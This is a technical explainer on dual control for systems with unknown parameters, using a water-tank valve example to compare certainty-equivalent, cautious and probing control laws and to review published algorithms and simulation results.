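Adding a penalty U on actions gives a compromise between the two rules, but it does not always avoid both failures. With U = 1, the certainty-equivalent action for the nearly unknown valve would be −0.4 instead of −2, which is informative and much less violent. But the rule would also give −0.4 to an operator who had used the valve for years and knew that its gain was 0.5, when she should give it two full turns. And if the estimated gain were close to zero, the penalized controller would hardly act at all, like a cautious one.

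Another option is to give s less weight in the cautious rule. This makes every action larger, including those where caution was justified. But when the water is at the mark, the valve still stays shut.

The cautious rule contains no error that tuning could correct. Klenske and Hennig note that it is exactly optimal when one step remains, so it gives the right last action for every controller, including an ideal dual one. The certainty-equivalent rule ignores uncertainty, so it learns only when its correction happens to be large.

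Penalizing the present variance wouldn't change either rule's action, because past actions have already determined that variance. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, states that a useful extra term must reflect the quality of the estimates and depend on the action the controller is about to choose.

For the nearly unknown valve, three-tenths of a turn would cut the variance from 100 to 10 but raise the expected squared miss from 2 to about 11. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many minutes are left, which neither formula includes.

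## How much should an optimal controller probe?

Dynamic programming accounts for the time left by assigning to each hyperstate the cost of the rest of the shift, assuming the operator acts as well as possible from then on. A probe is worth making if it leads to hyperstates where this cost is lower by more than the cost of the probe.

### The Bellman equation

Let Vₙ(x, m, s) be the lowest expected cost of the next n steps, starting from state x with an estimate m of the gain and a variance s. The Bellman equation builds this cost from the cost with one step fewer:

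Vₙ(x, m, s) = min over u of { U·u² + E[x'²] + E[Vₙ₋₁(x', m', s')] }

Primes mark the values one step later, and V₀ is zero. The cautious rule minimizes the sum of the first two terms, which are the penalty on the action and the expected squared miss at the next step. Learning enters the calculation only through the last term, the expected value of V at the next hyperstate.

The action affects every part of that hyperstate. It moves the state, and it lowers the variance to s·Q/(u²·s + Q), which the operator can calculate in advance. She can't calculate her next estimate in advance, because it depends on how far the new level differs from the one she predicted:

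m' = m + [s·u / (u²·s + Q)]·(x' − a·x − m·u)

With one step left, the last term is zero and the equation gives the cautious rule. Putting that rule's action back into the equation gives its expected cost:

V₁(x, m, s) = a²·x²·(U + s) / (U + m² + s) + Q

For water four centimetres low, an estimate of 2 and a variance of 1, this comes to 4.2, the figure for the cautious 1.6 turns. It rises with s, so the operator would benefit from knowing her valve better. But her last reading arrives after her last action, too late to use. Probing therefore needs at least two steps, one to produce the reading and another to act on it.

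With two steps left, she has to average V₁ over the possible outcomes of her action. When U is zero, the part that varies is a²·x'²·s'/(m'² + s'). The new level and the new estimate both depend on the same random surprise, so she has to average one quadratic divided by another under a bell curve, and that average has no elementary formula. A computer can calculate it for one action at a time and search for the best action, but this gives V₂ only as a table of numbers. To get V₃, the computer must average over that table for every candidate action in every hyperstate, then repeat the process for each earlier minute of the shift.

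The operator doesn't have to wait for any of this during her shift. Åström describes the optimal controller as an estimator, which updates the hyperstate after each measurement, followed by a fixed function that turns the hyperstate into an action. The engineer could compute this function beforehand and store it in a table, but in most problems the table would be too large. The tank needs three numbers, whereas a belief about four unknown parameters needs four estimates and ten variances and covariances. With only 20 values for each, the table would have more than 10¹⁸ entries, even without the state. If the belief isn't a bell curve, the hyperstate includes a whole probability distribution.

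In 1975 Åström put the practical limit at one unknown parameter, or at most two. He blamed this difficulty for turning the 1960s enthusiasm for nonlinear stochastic control into despair. He also quoted the control theorist W. M. Wonham's 1968 conclusion that, with computing capacity and control force fixed, "little more can be achieved by subtle changes in control logic".

### A valve that may work backwards

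A problem with a smaller belief shows the whole calculation. Suppose the operator knows that each turn moves the water by exactly one centimetre, but someone has refitted the valve and she doesn't know which way it now works. The gain b is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and she has two minutes left:

x1 = x0 + b·u0 + noise

x2 = x1 + b·u1 + noise

She wants to minimize the expected value of x1² + x2² + U·(u0² + u1²). Her belief is now described by a single number m, the mean of b, which starts at 0 and would be 1 or −1 if she were certain of b.

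Both simple rules leave the valve shut. A certainty-equivalent controller assumes the gain is 0, so it calculates no benefit from opening the valve. The cautious action, −m·x0/(1 + U), is also zero because m = 0. Neither controller learns anything in the first minute, so both keep the valve shut in the second, for a total expected cost of 2·x0² + 3Q.

If she turns the valve, Bayes' rule compares how well the observed movement fits each direction. The odds in favour of +1 become e raised to the power 2·u0·(x1 − x0)/Q, and the mean of b becomes

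m = tanh(u0·(x1 − x0) / Q)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Take x0 = 3 and Q = 1, and suppose she gives the valve two turns. If the level goes from 3 to 5.5, m is 0.9999 and she can be practically sure that the valve works in the positive direction. If it only reaches 3.2, m is 0.38 and she still has serious doubts.

Now take the last action. Because b² is 1 whichever way the valve works, the expected cost of choosing u1 is

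x1² + 2·m·x1·u1 + (1 + U)·u1² + Q

The best choice is u1 = −m·x1/(1 + U), and it leaves an expected cost of

x1²·(1 − m²/(1 + U)) + Q

An operator who has learned nothing can't remove any of x1², but one who is certain of the valve's effect can remove all of it if turning the valve carries no penalty.

For the first action, she averages this over the possible values of x1 and adds the costs of the first minute:

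expected total = U·u0² + 2·(x0² + u0² + Q) + Q − E[x1²·m²] / (1 + U)

The factor of 2 is there because a probe that pushes the water away from the mark counts in the first minute and, unless she corrects it, again in the second. The last term is what she saves by learning. With x0 = 3, Q = 1 and U = 0, numerical integration gives these costs:

| First action, in turns | Expected x1² | Expected x2² | Total |
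|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 5.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.6 | 12.6 | 2.5 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Two turns add 4 to the cost of the first minute and cut the cost of the second minute by more than 9. The best probe is slightly smaller, about 1.6 turns. Noise then makes the water appear to move the wrong way about 5 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent after two turns, but the smaller disturbance is worth the extra risk. Three turns make her almost certain of the direction, but the total cost is nearly as high as if she had done nothing.

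Which way she first turns the valve doesn't matter, because either direction has an even chance of making the level worse. An operator who knew which way the valve worked would have an expected cost of only 2, because she could correct the three-centimetre error at once. Most of the 15.1 comes from having to wait a minute before making that correction.

### When a small probe pays

For a very small probe, tanh(z) is close to z, so m² is about u0²·(x1 − x0)²/Q². Averaging over the noise gives the approximate change in expected cost compared with leaving the valve shut:

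u0²·[2 + U − (3 + x0²/Q) / (1 + U)]

The term 2 + U is the penalty for probing, and the fraction is the value of what the probe reveals. If U is zero, the bracket equals −1 − x0²/Q, which is negative for every starting level, so doing nothing is never best. This holds even when the water starts exactly at the mark, because noise will move it during the first minute and the operator will want to know how to bring it back.

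If U is 1, a small probe is worthwhile only when x0² is greater than 3Q, which means the water must start more than 1.7 standard deviations of the noise from the mark. The penalty makes probing less worthwhile in two ways. It applies to the probe itself, and it makes the operator correct less of the error later, so she has less use for the knowledge. Once U is above about 0.3, there are already starting levels at which she should leave the valve alone.

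The formula is reliable only near zero. In the example with x0 = 3 and U = 0, it predicts that half a turn saves 2.5, but the true saving is 1.9. For two turns, it predicts a saving of 40, almost twice the cost of doing nothing.

Because the test is local, it can also miss a large probe that would be worthwhile. Suppose the first action carried an extra penalty of 1 for each turn, in either direction. A twentieth of a turn would add a penalty of 0.05 and save only 0.025, so probing would fail the test. Two turns would add a penalty of 2 but save 5.4.

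Without that charge, the test happens to settle the matter in this example. When U is zero, the expected part of x1² that the operator fails to correct in the second minute is

e^(−u0²/2Q) · E[(x0² + z²) / cosh(u0·z/Q)]

where z has the same distribution as the noise and cosh is a function that equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions. As u0² increases, the exponential and the average both fall, but more and more slowly. Each additional unit of u0² therefore buys less than the one before, while its price stays the same. If the smallest probe isn't worth its price, no larger one is. A positive U rescales the benefit and the price without changing this.

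How much the operator should probe also depends on her starting belief. If she were 90 percent sure that the valve worked in the positive direction, m would be 0.8 and the cautious action with U = 0 would be 2.4 turns. This is larger than the best probe in the fifty-fifty case, so her ordinary correction would almost certainly reveal the direction. The simple rules do worst in this problem when she is completely undecided, because they then set the action to zero.

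### Optimal laws over longer horizons

Exact formulas for the optimal dual control law are rare. Sternby (1976), in *A simple dual control problem with an analytical solution*, found one by replacing the continuous state with a four-state Markov chain. The system jumps at random among the four states, and the controller's action changes the probabilities of the jumps. Sternby compared the optimal law's performance with that of several simpler laws.

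The problem of the tank with an unknown gain has to be solved numerically. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, did this for a = 1 and no penalty on actions. An integrator is a system that keeps whatever is added to it, as the tank keeps its water. The solution depends on only two ratios, so the table needs two dimensions instead of three. One ratio is the size of the deviation relative to the standard deviation of the noise, d = |x|/√Q. The other is the size of the estimated gain relative to its standard deviation, c = |m|/√s.

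Åström gives a formula that approximates their solution when the horizon is long. The controller should make the certainty-equivalent correction, −x/m, multiplied by

(0.56·c + c²) / (2.2 + 0.08·c + c²) + 1.9·c / [d·(1.7 + c⁴)]

The first fraction is nearly the same as the cautious rule's c²/(1 + c²). For c = 2, for instance, they are 0.805 and 0.8. The second fraction is the probe. Since it has d in the denominator, multiplying it by the correction cancels the deviation, and what remains is an extra turn of

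1.9·√(Q/s) / (1.7 + c⁴)

in the same direction as the correction. So the optimal law is roughly the cautious law plus a fixed push, whose size depends on the uncertainty about the valve and not on the water level. The push shrinks rapidly once the estimate is several times its standard deviation.

For a noise variance of 1, this formula gives the following actions, in turns of the valve regardless of direction. Three of the situations come from the earlier comparison of the simple rules.

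| Deviation | Estimated gain | Variance of estimate | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Dual, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

When the water is far from the mark, even the cautious correction is informative, so the optimal law adds only a little to it.

The cautious controller turned off when the valve was nearly unknown, with a variance of 100. In that case, the optimal action is almost thirty times the cautious one but only a fourteenth of the certainty-equivalent one. It lowers the variance from 100 to about 34 and raises the expected squared miss from 2 to 3.8. This probe is much gentler than the three-tenths of a turn considered earlier, which would have raised the miss to 11. With a long shift ahead, the operator can spread her learning over several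 minutes.

In the last row, the optimal action is bolder than the action under either simple rule. This happens when the deviation is about the size of the noise or smaller and the estimate is imprecise. The certainty-equivalent controller acts more boldly than the cautious one, but it still does too little near the mark. If the water is exactly at the mark, the optimal law still makes the push, in either direction.

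The size of this push depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose the water is at the mark, the estimated gain is zero and its variance is 1. For a long shift, the formula gives about 1.1 turns. With only two minutes left, direct calculation gives about 0.27 turns, and the push lowers the expected cost by only one percent, from 3 to 2.97. Probing is optimal here whenever at least two steps remain, but an operator near the end of her shift would lose little by skipping it.

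Åström also simulated the optimal law on an integrator whose gain drifted over a tenfold range and changed sign halfway through. Both simple rules fail on this kind of plant, but the dual controller had little difficulty. It started probing well before the gain changed sign, and alternated between caution and probing while the gain passed through zero.

Faster computers have made small problems like this one routine. *Solving Adaptive Optimal Control Problems with Dynamic Programming* (2017), a master's thesis, solved the integrator problem to the desired accuracy in reasonable time, along with a problem in which the controller must finish a manoeuvre as quickly as possible without knowing how well its brakes work. But the table grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, which faster computers can't overcome, so larger problems need approximations. In an early example, *Dual Control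 of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) used a small neural network to compute a nearly optimal law for the integrator with a varying gain.

### Why unstable systems call for more probing

The integrator is on the border between stable and unstable systems because it neither reduces a deviation nor makes it grow. Bernhardsson (1989), in *Dual control of a first‐order system with two possible gains*, studied systems on both sides of this border. His system follows the running model with a known coefficient a, and its gain can take only two values, as with the valve that may work backwards. He solved the Bellman equation numerically for different values of a. When a was small, the optimal controller did not probe. As he made the system less stable, the controller probed in a wider range of situations.

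The two-minute example shows why. With the coefficient a included, the change in expected cost from a small probe is about

u0²·[1 + a² + U − a²·(3 + a²·x0²/Q) / (1 + U)]

The loss from probing contains a² because part of the disturbance carries over to the second minute. The value of probing also contains a², and a⁴ in the term with x0, because a deviation that would fade by itself isn't worth learning to correct. As a increases, the value grows faster than the loss.

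With U = 1 again and a = 0.5, a small probe is worthwhile only if the water starts more than 7.7 noise standard deviations from the mark. Without control, the water level has a standard deviation of about 1.15 times that of the noise, so it will practically never get that far. The threshold falls to 1.7 when a = 1 and 0.6 when a = 1.5. When a is above 2, a small probe is worthwhile from any starting level.

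An unstable system gives the controller a stronger reason to learn quickly, but it also makes a probe in the wrong direction more harmful. In this model, the first effect is larger. However, the model has quadratic costs and no state from which the system cannot recover, so a later action can always correct a bad probe.

In *Dual Control*, Rantzer points out that the optimal controller becomes active when uncertainty about the gain is large, both in Bernhardsson's solution, which assumes two possible gains, and in Åström and Helmersson's, which assumes a bell curve. He considers such solutions fragile because they depend on correct assumptions about the system's structure.

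### A proof that the calculation converges

To find a rule for an unlimited horizon, an engineer applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the numbers in her tables stop changing. She needs to know that they will converge to the true optimal cost.

Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) prove this in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* for a problem without dynamics. The controller chooses u and measures an unknown θ times u, plus noise, as in the single decision that led to the heat equation, but now it repeats this forever. Each step's cost counts α times as much as the one before, with α between 0 and 1, to keep the total finite.

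For a single unknown parameter, the belief changes in the same way as the tank operator's, with the same formula for the variance. The new estimate can be written as

m' = m + [s·u / √(Q + u²·s)]·ε

Here ε is the surprise in the measurement, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1.

The usual proof that repeated calculation converges needs costs that stay below some fixed limit, and squared costs don't. Kiefer and Nyarko had proved convergence in the late 1980s for bounded costs and a limited range of actions. Wang and his colleagues' way around this is to measure every error relative to

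v = 1 + m² + s

This works because a measurement only moves variance from the controller's uncertainty to its next estimate. The expected value of v after the next measurement therefore equals its current value, whatever the controller does.

Each application of the Bellman equation is therefore a contraction. If two candidate cost functions differ by at most some multiple of v, then after one application they differ by at most α times that multiple. Whatever the starting guess, ten rounds reduce the largest error relative to v at least a thousandfold when α = 0.5, and the same reduction takes 66 rounds when α = 0.9. The equation has only one solution that grows no faster than v, and under mild conditions that solution is the optimal cost. There is also an optimal rule that depends only on the current belief and never changes with time. The calculation still converges with numerical errors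 in every round, as long as they shrink towards zero.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theory with a controller that tries to match its action u to the unknown θ. Their cost is the expected value of (u − θ)² + θ², with a noise variance of 1 and α = 0.5. No action can change θ², so only (u − m)² + s matters. The obvious rule, u = m, minimizes the cost of the current step.

Suppose the estimate is 0 and its variance is 3. The obvious rule chooses 0, learns nothing, and so keeps choosing 0 forever. Leaving out θ², its total cost is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6. If the controller instead chooses 1 once, this adds 1 to the cost of that step but reduces the variance to 0.75. Even if it never learned anything more, its total cost would be 4.75.

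Their numerical map of the optimal rule has the same shape. The optimal action stays within 0.1 of the estimate over much of the map. It is noticeably larger in magnitude than the estimate where the estimate is near zero and the variance is high, because the obvious action would reveal little about a parameter that is still very uncertain.

The proof doesn't quite cover the problem in the paper's title, because it replaces the bell-curve surprise ε with a discrete one that has the same mean and variance but can take only a countable list of values. In the numerical example, ε is always either +1 or −1. The identity for v depends only on the mean and variance, so it holds for the bell curve too. But when the surprise and the choice of actions are both continuous, the lowest cost can be a function too irregular to average in the ordinary way. Using a discrete surprise avoids the extra mathematics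 this would require.

The two versions can still have different optimal actions. If the estimate is 0, for example, the fourth power of the next estimate is on average three times as large with the bell curve as with the two-valued surprise, and this difference affects a future cost that isn't quadratic. Wang and colleagues don't establish how much the optimal costs and actions can differ. Their model also has no state that carries over from one step to the next, so their results don't apply directly to a tank in which a bad probe leaves the water at the wrong level.

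## How are dual controllers built, and do they perform better?

For all but the smallest problems, engineers have to replace the Bellman table with something they can compute. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (Paulen and Fikar, 2019) divides the resulting controllers into two families. In an explicit method, the designer takes a simpler rule and adds a reason to probe. In an implicit method, the controller probes because it forecasts how its actions will affect later costs, usually by approximating the Bellman equation.

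### Adding a reason to probe

The simplest explicit method adds a small disturbance to the action the simpler rule recommends. Other designs require the actions to generate a minimum amount of information, or reward the controller for lowering its uncertainty.

Suppose the water in the tank is at the mark, the operator's estimate of the gain is 1 with a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. The cautious rule minimizes 2u² and leaves the valve shut. A designer who wants some probing can add the next variance, multiplied by a weight λ:

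2u² + λ / (1 + u²)

The operator still keeps the valve shut when λ is 2 or below, and opens it one full turn when λ is 8. The long-horizon optimum is about 0.7 turns, which corresponds to a λ of about 4.5, but an operator with one minute left should use a λ of zero. The designer therefore has to set by hand the value of information that dynamic programming would have calculated. A fixed information requirement has the same weakness. Heirung, Ydstie and Foss warn in *Dual adaptive model predictive control* that such a requirement can make a controller disturb the process more than is worthwhile.

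Implicit methods don't need this weight, but they take more computation. Paulen and Fikar's controller, designed for a filtration plant, builds a tree of possible parameter values over the first steps of the plan and predicts how measurements would narrow the range in each branch. To keep the tree small, it stops branching early and uses a formula for the best operation after that point.

### Tse and Bar-Shalom's algorithm

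Tse, Bar-Shalom and Meier published an influential implicit method in 1973. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give a full derivation and split the expected cost into three terms. At every step, the controller evaluates a series of candidate actions, and for each one it does the following:

1. It predicts the next state, then plans the rest of the run as if its estimates were exact and there were no noise. The result is the nominal trajectory.
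2. It approximates the cost of departures from that trajectory by a quadratic function. Noise and errors in the estimates cause the departures, and later actions can respond to them as measurements arrive. The approximate problem resembles a linear-quadratic one, so the controller can find those responses by working backwards.
3. It calculates how uncertain it would be at each later step of the nominal trajectory.
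4. It adds the three terms of the cost.

The deterministic term is the cost of the nominal trajectory. The caution term covers present uncertainty and future noise. The candidate action can't remove these, but it can change how much they affect the cost. The probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions, which an informative action can reduce. A numerical search finds the candidate with the lowest total. The controller applies it, takes a measurement and starts again. A run of 20 steps, with three state variables and six unknown parameters, took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 mainframe.

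For the tank with two minutes left and no penalty on turning the valve, the terms come to

deterministic = (x + m·u)²

caution = s·u² + 2Q

probing = s'·(x + m·u)² / m²

where s' is the variance of the gain estimate after the next reading. The first two terms alone give the cautious rule. In the third, (x + m·u)/m is the size of the turn that the operator expects to need in the second minute. The square of that turn, multiplied by s', is the squared miss she should expect from not knowing the gain exactly. A larger turn now lowers s'.

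With a noise variance of 1, minimizing the total gives these actions, in turns of the valve regardless of direction:

| Deviation | Estimated gain | Variance of estimate | Cautious | Tse and Bar-Shalom | Dual, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.62 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

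The algorithm does well when the water is far from the mark. Near the mark it can probe too little or too much, and exactly at the mark it doesn't probe. The nominal trajectory leaves out the noise that will later push the water away, so the plan contains no future correction that would require the operator to know the gain. A longer shift doesn't help, because the planned second turn brings the water exactly to the mark and no turns follow it.

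The approximation can still be good. Klenske and Hennig tried it on a two-step problem with an estimated gain of 1 and a variance of 10. Its cost curve was much closer than the certainty-equivalent curve to a nearly exact one that they computed by random sampling.

### Seven cases, ten thousand runs each

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested the algorithm on a two-step problem small enough that the best first action can be found. The state starts at zero, but a constant push moves it away from zero at each step, like a steady inflow into the tank. The controller knows everything except the gain. After it sees the result of its first action, the best second action is the cautious one, so every rule used it and the rules differed only in their first action.

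For each rule in each of seven cases, they simulated 10,000 runs, drawing the true gain from the controller's prior belief. They reused the same random numbers for every first action, which makes small differences in average cost easier to trust. They found the best first action by searching with the same kind of simulation. The passive planner in the table below, of the kind Tse described, plans as if no more measurements will arrive.

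| Case | Certainty equivalence | Passive planner | Tse and Bar-Shalom | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.158 | 17.239 | 17.350 | 17.230 |
| II | 17.178 | 12.533 | 12.652 | 12.497 |
| III | 18.474 | 14.554 | 15.070 | 14.538 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
| VI | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

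In case I, the estimated gain is −0.5 with a variance of 0.5. Certainty equivalence gives a first action of 2.53. The algorithm's caution term rises steeply with the size of the action and its probing term falls only slowly, so the algorithm's first action is 1.33. The best action is 1.63, and the passive planner comes closer to it than the algorithm does, with 1.71. The planner had the lower average cost in six of the seven cases, usually by a small margin. Two other learning rules, by the economists Elizabeth Chase MacRae and Gregory Chow, showed no consistent advantage either. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed the planner's success to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since its ordinary corrections revealed much about the gain.

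Case IV is the exception because the estimated gain is zero. Every other rule then chooses an action of zero and learns nothing, while the push carries the state to about 3.5 and then to about 6. The best first action, 1.67, raises the expected cost of the first step by about 1 and reduces that of the second by about 7.5. The algorithm chose 2.40 and still achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement.

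It probed too hard because its quadratic approximation overestimates what the controller can do with the knowledge. If the gain turns out to be 0.7, for example, the approximation assumes a second action of about −21, although about −7 would be best. The formulas for case IV reproduce the choice of 2.40, but they give a predicted total cost of about −15, which is impossible because a sum of squares can't be negative.

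In case VII, the same approximation makes the value of learning far too small. The position after the first step carries no penalty there, so probing is cheap, and the best first action is 0.85. The algorithm chose 0.08 and did worse than certainty equivalence, which chose 0.34 and learned more by accident. Write y for the position that the state would reach without a second action. The best second action is

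−b·y / (0.2 + b²)

This hardly changes when b differs slightly from its estimate of −0.5, so an approximation based on small changes in b assigns almost no value to learning b. But there is nearly a one-in-four chance that b is positive, in which case the second action should go in the opposite direction.

### When the controller overvalues information

Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, simplified the algorithm for large economic models and tested it over ten periods. The controller had to keep the state near zero for nine periods and then bring it to a target in the tenth. Acting was almost free, and five earlier observations had given the controller rough estimates of all the coefficients. In the first experiment, the true gain was only 0.1, and Norman varied the final target. These are the average costs over 100 runs:

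| Final target | Model known | Certainty equivalence | Passive cautious rule | Dual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.36 | 9.67 | 10.49 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 31.98 | 46.53 | 18.72 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

The dual rule did no better than the passive cautious one when the target was zero. With a target of 1,000, the last action had to be very large, so a small error in the estimated gain caused a huge miss. The dual rule avoided most of the resulting loss by experimenting earlier, when mistakes did little harm.

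The second experiment kept the target at 10 but raised two coefficients to 1: the gain and the one that carries the state forward. This time the dual rule did worse, so Norman repeated the test twice to check. Over all three sets of runs, the dual rule averaged 20.54 and the passive rule 15.94, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The dual rule's poor results came from runs that began with an estimated gain close to zero. In one of them the estimate was 0.157, less than a sixth of the true value. The passive rule's first action was −0.98. The dual rule's was −8.1, because the low estimate implied that actions would have little effect. That action threw the state to −8.4, and the dual rule had to use the next period to correct it. Its total cost was 47.7, against 12.4 for the passive rule.

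A dual controller predicts how much a probe will disturb the system by using the same uncertain estimates that the probe is meant to improve, so if it underestimates the gain, it also underestimates the disturbance. Such errors don't contradict the theorem that the best active plan is at least as good as the best passive one, because Norman's rule only approximates the best plan, and he started it with least-squares estimates from a few observations instead of a correct prior belief. When he raised the target to 1,000 in the same system, the dual rule again did better over 20 runs, averaging 2,737 against 10,225 (lower is better).

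### Rewarding all learning equally

An explicit controller can waste effort by learning things it will never use. Klenske and Hennig compared a version of the Tse and Bar-Shalom method for nonlinear systems against certainty equivalence and against a controller that received a bonus for reducing any parameter's variance. They ran each controller 50 times on four simulated tasks.

| Average cost | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Exploration bonus | Dual |
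|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step linear system | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Cart with a free period | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart with an irrelevant parameter | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart with drifting parameters | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In the second task, a cart on an uneven rail first has to stay exactly in place. Its position then doesn't matter for a while, and after that it has to reach a series of positions precisely. The certainty-equivalent controller hardly moved during the first two periods, so it began the third with a poor model. The controller with the bonus explored from the start, when movement was penalized. The dual controller waited until the second period to explore.

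In the third task, the cart's route crosses only one of two bumps in the rail. The bonus controller sometimes gathered information about the other bump, which the dual controller ignored. In the last task, the controller's model assumes that the parameters drift, so its uncertainty about a bump keeps growing after the cart has passed it. The bonus controller kept disturbing the cart to reduce this uncertainty, even though the information was no longer useful.

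The bonus controller's results depend on the bonus weight. With a weight of zero, it would be identical to certainty equivalence, so its cost of 84.91 is partly evidence of a badly chosen weight. The dual controller's advantage over certainty equivalence was 21 percent in the second task but 8 or 9 percent in the others. In the two-step task, the difference of 0.07 is smaller than the certainty-equivalent average's standard error of about 0.10, although the shared random seeds make the comparison somewhat more precise than that error suggests.

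### Predictive control and industrial use

Many industrial controllers now use model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, subject to limits on the inputs and outputs, then carries out the first action and plans again. This repeated planning makes model predictive control a natural method to extend with active learning.

Heirung and colleagues designed such a controller for systems whose output depends on past inputs but not on past outputs. In these systems, the planned inputs determine how fast the variance of the parameter estimates will fall. The controller therefore minimizes the predicted tracking error plus a term for the variance of the output. The variance term favors informative inputs without a separate weight.

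They rightly conclude that probing and control are not rival goals, since both serve a single expected cost. However, a larger action can still raise the cost of one step and lower the cost of another, as Bar-Shalom and Tse's cost terms show.

The reward is also inexact. Better knowledge of the parameters can improve the result only if the controller changes its inputs when it plans again, and the formula doesn't calculate those changes. Heirung and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reproduce the dynamic programming solution, because it doesn't predict how future outputs will change the estimates.

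The experimenters tested the controller in a simulation without noise. While the output was resting at its target, the system's four parameters changed without moving the output, so a certainty-equivalent controller could not detect the change. When the target moved, 14 steps after the change, that controller's output fell below the lower limit and oscillated. The dual controller had probed for about five steps in the meantime, and its output moved smoothly to the new target. But it probed because the experimenters had reset its variances from zero to a high value shortly after the change. The example shows what a controller can do once it has been given a signal that its model may be wrong, and it gives no average costs over repeated runs.

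Some recent designs separate the experiment from the control that follows. In *Sequential learning and control*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023) first excite a linear system with a sum of sine waves, choosing the amplitudes so that the data reduce the uncertainty that matters for control. Before the experiment starts, they can bound how much uncertainty will remain, and they design a controller that meets a performance target with high probability whatever the new estimates turn out to be. Their bounds rely on a long period of exploration. They demonstrate the advantage over random exploration on a system chosen because it is hard to learn, so it remains unclear how much either kind of exploration improves on passive learning.

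"Dual control for exploration and exploitation" is for systems in which even the target is unknown. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an electric car whose best cruising speed depends on wind, load and the road. The controller keeps several estimates of that best speed. It chooses the motor force that keeps the car's predicted speed close to the average of the estimates while reducing their predicted spread.

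Dong and colleagues developed a faster way to solve this problem. Over a simulated drive, the car's cumulative regret (the total reward it lost by not travelling at the best speed) was 0.47, compared with 2.99 for an older version that only takes a step in the direction of improvement. Both versions use the same objective, so the difference measures the benefit of solving it properly, not of probing. The new version took at most 83 microseconds per decision on an embedded vehicle processor, so computation is no longer an obstacle for a problem of this size.

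Dual control is well suited to wood-chip refiners in pulp mills because their gain changes sign. A refiner grinds chips between two plates, and moving the plates closer together normally increases the load on the motor. If the gap becomes too small, the pad of pulp between the plates collapses, and closing the gap further reduces the load. A controller designed only for the normal relationship will then respond to the falling load by closing the gap, which reduces the load further. Allison, Dumont and colleagues developed a dual controller for the motor load in the 1990s and applied it in industry.

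### Where probing makes a large difference

Engineers can also use the split into three terms to estimate in advance whether a dual controller is worth the extra effort. *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) reprints a 1981 paper that applies the split to three larger problems. In the first, an interceptor with six unknown parameters has to reach a target at step 20, and its position before then doesn't matter. The probing term made up about 80 percent of the expected cost. In an earlier simulation of the same problem, the dual controller's cost was about 85 percent lower than the certainty-equivalence controller's, though over only 20 runs.

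The other two problems used models of the US economy, both based on the same data, in which government spending had to keep output, investment and consumption near their targets for seven quarters. In the smaller model, with five poorly known parameters, the caution term dominated. In the larger one, with three unknown parameters, the deterministic term dominated and certainty equivalence was almost optimal. The probing term was negligible in both. Experimenting can therefore have little value even when a model is very uncertain, if the controller can't learn much in the time available or wouldn't act very differently afterwards.

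The probing term also makes the best action harder to find. Large actions in either direction are informative, so the total cost can have two minima, and a search that starts near the worse one may miss the better one. In a two-step example, Bar-Shalom found one minimum when the penalty on the final state was low and two when it was high. The two minima moved further apart as the penalty increased.

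The same report contains a 1980 study by Carl Wenk and Bar-Shalom, in which one of two models is correct but the controller is uncertain which. To plan ahead, it replaces all the beliefs that could result from the next measurement with two representative ones. It then calculates the later cost for each combination of belief and true model, including those in which the measurement happened to favor the wrong model.

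In 200 simulations of each of two five-step tasks, with a heavy penalty for missing the target at the final step, the dual controller's average cost was 31 percent below that of the better passive rule in the first task and 50 percent below it in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. In the second task, the average cost was 264 and 221 for the two passive rules, about 110 for the dual controller, and 60.5 for a controller that knew the correct model.

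Wenk and Bar-Shalom expected the largest gains when the final penalty is heavy and the control period is relatively short. A longer horizon makes probing more valuable by giving the controller more time to use what it learns, but it also gives a passive controller more time to learn by accident. Deliberate probing therefore helps most when there is enough time to use the knowledge but ordinary control would not produce it soon enough. If ordinary control would never produce it, as in a turn-off, a longer horizon only makes probing more valuable.

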